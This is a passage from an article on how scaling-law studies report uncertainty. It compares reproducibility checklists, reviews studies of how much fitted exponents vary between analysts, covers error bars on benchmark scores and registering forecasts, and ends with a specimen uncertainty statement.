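To make scaling studies easier to reproduce, Li and colleagues wrote a checklist of 24 questions in four groups: the formula, the training, the data collection and the curve fitting. Their one-page summary mentions only "validation" of the law, but the full version in the appendix is more specific. The table compares the full version with the NeurIPS checklist.

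| What studies leave out | NeurIPS, 2026 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Part of the general question on error bars | No question |
| Intervals on fitted values | Part of the general question on error bars | One of three suggested ways to check the law |
| Prediction intervals | No specific question | No specific question |
| Excluded runs | Only the compute spent on unreported experiments | Whether the fit uses all data points, and whether the team dropped outliers |
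| The loss of each run | Part of the general question on code and data | Questions about trained models and code, but not losses |

In their checklist, Li and colleagues suggest checking a law by extrapolation, confidence intervals or goodness of fit. These are only suggestions, so a team can complete the checklist without calculating an interval. Li and colleagues do this in their own sample answers, writing that they checked correctness only by comparing their results with published ones.

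The checklist is most useful for documenting how a team fitted its curve. One question covers the starting values of the search, which can decide the result. When Li and colleagues fitted the recovered DeepMind data starting from DeepMind's published values, they got nearly the same law, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A reader who saw only the final numbers could not tell that the first search had barely moved from its starting values.

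Good documentation still would not have revealed the error in DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The survey that accompanies the checklist has an entry for every detail of the study's curve fitting: the algorithm, loss function, settings and starting points. But an entry such as "Huber loss" does not show whether a team averaged the loss or summed it.

Answering the questions requires no new training. Li and colleagues avoid stricter rules because they know of no procedure that guarantees a good fit. They do recommend, for example, setting the learning rate by a fixed formula, because searching for the best rate for each model made their fits less stable. They suspect that the rates they tried missed the true optimum by a different amount for each model, which added noise.

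### Advice on which models to train

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* gives practical advice on making forecasts more accurate. It calls five models "a safe bet" and says they can be small. It recommends fitting the curve to losses from throughout each run, except the earliest ones. For some groups of models, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced the forecast error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. A team with enough compute can also train the target model for about 30% of its planned run and extrapolate from there.

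The guide warns that one outlier model can make a forecast inaccurate. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the curve to some of the models and tests it on the rest, did not identify such models. Training more models reduces the effect of any single one.

This advice improves the forecast but doesn't show how far off it could be. Five models are also too few for a good interval. The Hoffmann formula has five fitted parameters, so five final losses leave no extra data for estimating the error. Losses from earlier in the same runs can't replace separate runs, so a team that wants an interval needs more than five models, although the extra ones can be small and take little compute to train.

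### How far apart two exponents should be

Different groups can get different exponents from the same instructions, even with the same seed. Ding (2026) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, in which 127 graduate students applied six standard methods, including random forests and linear regression, to tabular data such as customer records.

Each student followed the same written protocol on three of 18 data sets. They trained each model on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the training set, and fitted

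error(N) = aN^−b + c

where N is the number of training rows, b is the exponent and c is the floor. Together they produced 11,536 training runs and 1,648 fitted curves. Most curves fitted well, with an R² above 0.8 for 77.7% of them.

The protocol fixed the seed, so students who made identical choices would have got identical exponents. The exponents differed in 58 of the 71 combinations of method and data set that at least five students had covered. Ding attributes the differences to choices the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories and fill in missing values. Across all 71 combinations, the standard deviation between students averaged 14.4% of the mean exponent.

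Ding concludes that a study by a single group should report intervals wide enough to allow for this 14%. Researchers should also require a gap of about 15% before calling two exponents different.

The average hides large differences between combinations:

| Standard deviation between students | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Below 5% of the mean exponent | 36 (51%) |
| 5% to 30% | 25 (35%) |
| 30% or more | 10 (14%) |

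Ding thinks the ten most variable combinations probably reflect programming errors. The most extreme, random forests on a diabetes data set, had a standard deviation of 72%. More than half of the combinations varied by less than 5%, so the 14% is an average that a few extreme cases pull up, not a "floor" as Ding calls it.

The 15% threshold is about right if the combined standard deviation is 5%. If the estimates are normally distributed, two groups measuring the same exponent would differ by more than 14% only 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 14.4%, they would differ by more than 15% almost half the time, and the threshold would have to be about 40% to bring that down to 5%. A single team comparing two exponents with the same code could use a lower threshold, because some errors would cancel.

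For language models, a 15% threshold would separate the Kaplan exponent for the best model size, 0.73, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.50. It would not separate DeepSeek's 0.578 from the 0.518 that Porian and colleagues found on the same text collection. The right threshold for language models could be quite different, though. Ding's largest data set had only 53,940 rows, none of the models were neural networks, and students may make more mistakes than experienced researchers. But a language-model study involves many more choices, and Porian and colleagues lowered their exponent by about 40% by changing the training set-up.

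Ding attached the NeurIPS checklist and answered "Yes" on error bars, pointing to 95% intervals for the exponents and to the variation between students. Some of those intervals are probably too narrow. For boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, Ding fitted a single exponent to all 18 data sets and got 0.555, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.579. The fit used 2,660 points from only 126 combinations of data set and training amount, each repeated by about 21 students with the same seed. If the repeats had all been identical, they would have added no information, and the interval should have been about five times as wide.

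Ding was more careful about whether each method has one exponent for all data sets. For five of the six methods, a single exponent fit the results almost as well as separate ones, with an R² at most 0.011 lower. Ding then shuffled the exponents between data sets, simulated new results and found that the gap was usually just as small, so the small gap was not evidence of a common exponent. Scaling-law researchers can run this kind of check without training new models.

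The students' runs took seconds to minutes on their own laptops. Repeating a language-model study independently would cost as much as the original. Giving the same finished runs to several analysts would be cheaper, but it would measure only differences in curve fitting, not in training.

### Repeats and benchmark scores

A repeated run is more informative if the team varies every arbitrary choice, including the initial weights, the order and sample of the training data, and the search for good settings. Repeating the search can multiply the compute required. Using a different seed for each model size takes no extra compute and keeps the whole curve from depending on one seed.

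Studies that forecast benchmark scores can also report the uncertainty from using a limited number of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers highlight the top score without testing whether its lead is statistically significant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, from ICLR Blogposts, also recommends confidence intervals and suggests hypothesis tests as a rough first filter.

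For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. If it attempted all 1,319 problems in the standard test set, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±2.4 points. The best forecast of this score missed by up to 3 points, so much of that error could come from the choice of questions. Calculating this interval takes no extra computation, but it does not cover variation between training runs.

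### Registering forecasts and publishing runs

Registering a forecast before a large run makes it harder for a team to hide that the forecast was wrong. The registration should include the formula, a list of the small runs used in the fit, and a prediction interval, which shows readers how large an error the team expected.

Registering a forecast requires no model training, but it can reveal a company's plans. The company could instead publish a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the forecast document) before the run and release the document afterward. Anyone could then confirm that the document had not been changed. The company could still withhold a forecast that failed, but readers would know that it existed.

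Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, quotes and strongly agrees with another writer on science reform who finds preregistration valuable but would not want to make it compulsory. The only rule Recht supports is a stronger norm of openness about code, data and models. Critics and supporters of error-bar rules could therefore both accept releasing run data.

For most purposes, it would be enough to publish a file with one line per run, listing the model size, number of tokens, final loss, seed, learning rate and whether the team used the run in its fit. Readers could then refit the curve with and without any excluded runs, and measure seed noise if the team had repeated some runs. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* goes further and urges developers to share losses and test results from several points in each run, even if they cannot release the models.

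The main obstacle is commercial secrecy, which NeurIPS accepts as a reason for not releasing code. A company that keeps its runs private could still publish the full set of bootstrap results for its fitted values. Readers could use these to calculate the uncertainty of a forecast, but they could not try another formula or check which runs the company had left out.

### A specimen uncertainty statement

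A useful statement can be short, as the example below for the invented study of five models shows. The statement includes the 3-million-parameter model that the team left out of its main fit and the four repeats of the 100-million-parameter run. Only the repeats need extra training, and they would add about 4% to the study's compute if the team trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter.

The statement gives forecasts from two formulas because their 95% prediction intervals do not overlap, so neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about which formula is right.

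> We trained six models with 3 million to 1 billion parameters, once each, and repeated the 100-million-parameter run with four new seeds. The five losses at that size had a standard deviation of 0.007 nats. We fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to the original runs of the five larger models. We left out the 3-million-parameter model after seeing that its loss was 0.20 above the line. The exponent is 0.076 (95% interval 0.072 to 0.081, calculated from the residuals). For a model with 100 billion parameters, we forecast a loss of 1.65 (95% prediction interval 1.59 to 1.71), assuming the line stays straight and our training settings still work at that size. Including the smallest model changes the forecast to 1.58 (1.43 to 1.75). Leaving it out but assuming a floor of 1 nat gives 1.78 (1.75 to 1.81). We have too few model sizes to tell which formula is right. We registered all three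 forecasts before starting the large run, and will count the main one as wrong if the loss falls outside 1.59 to 1.71. The accompanying file lists the settings, seed and final loss of all ten small runs.
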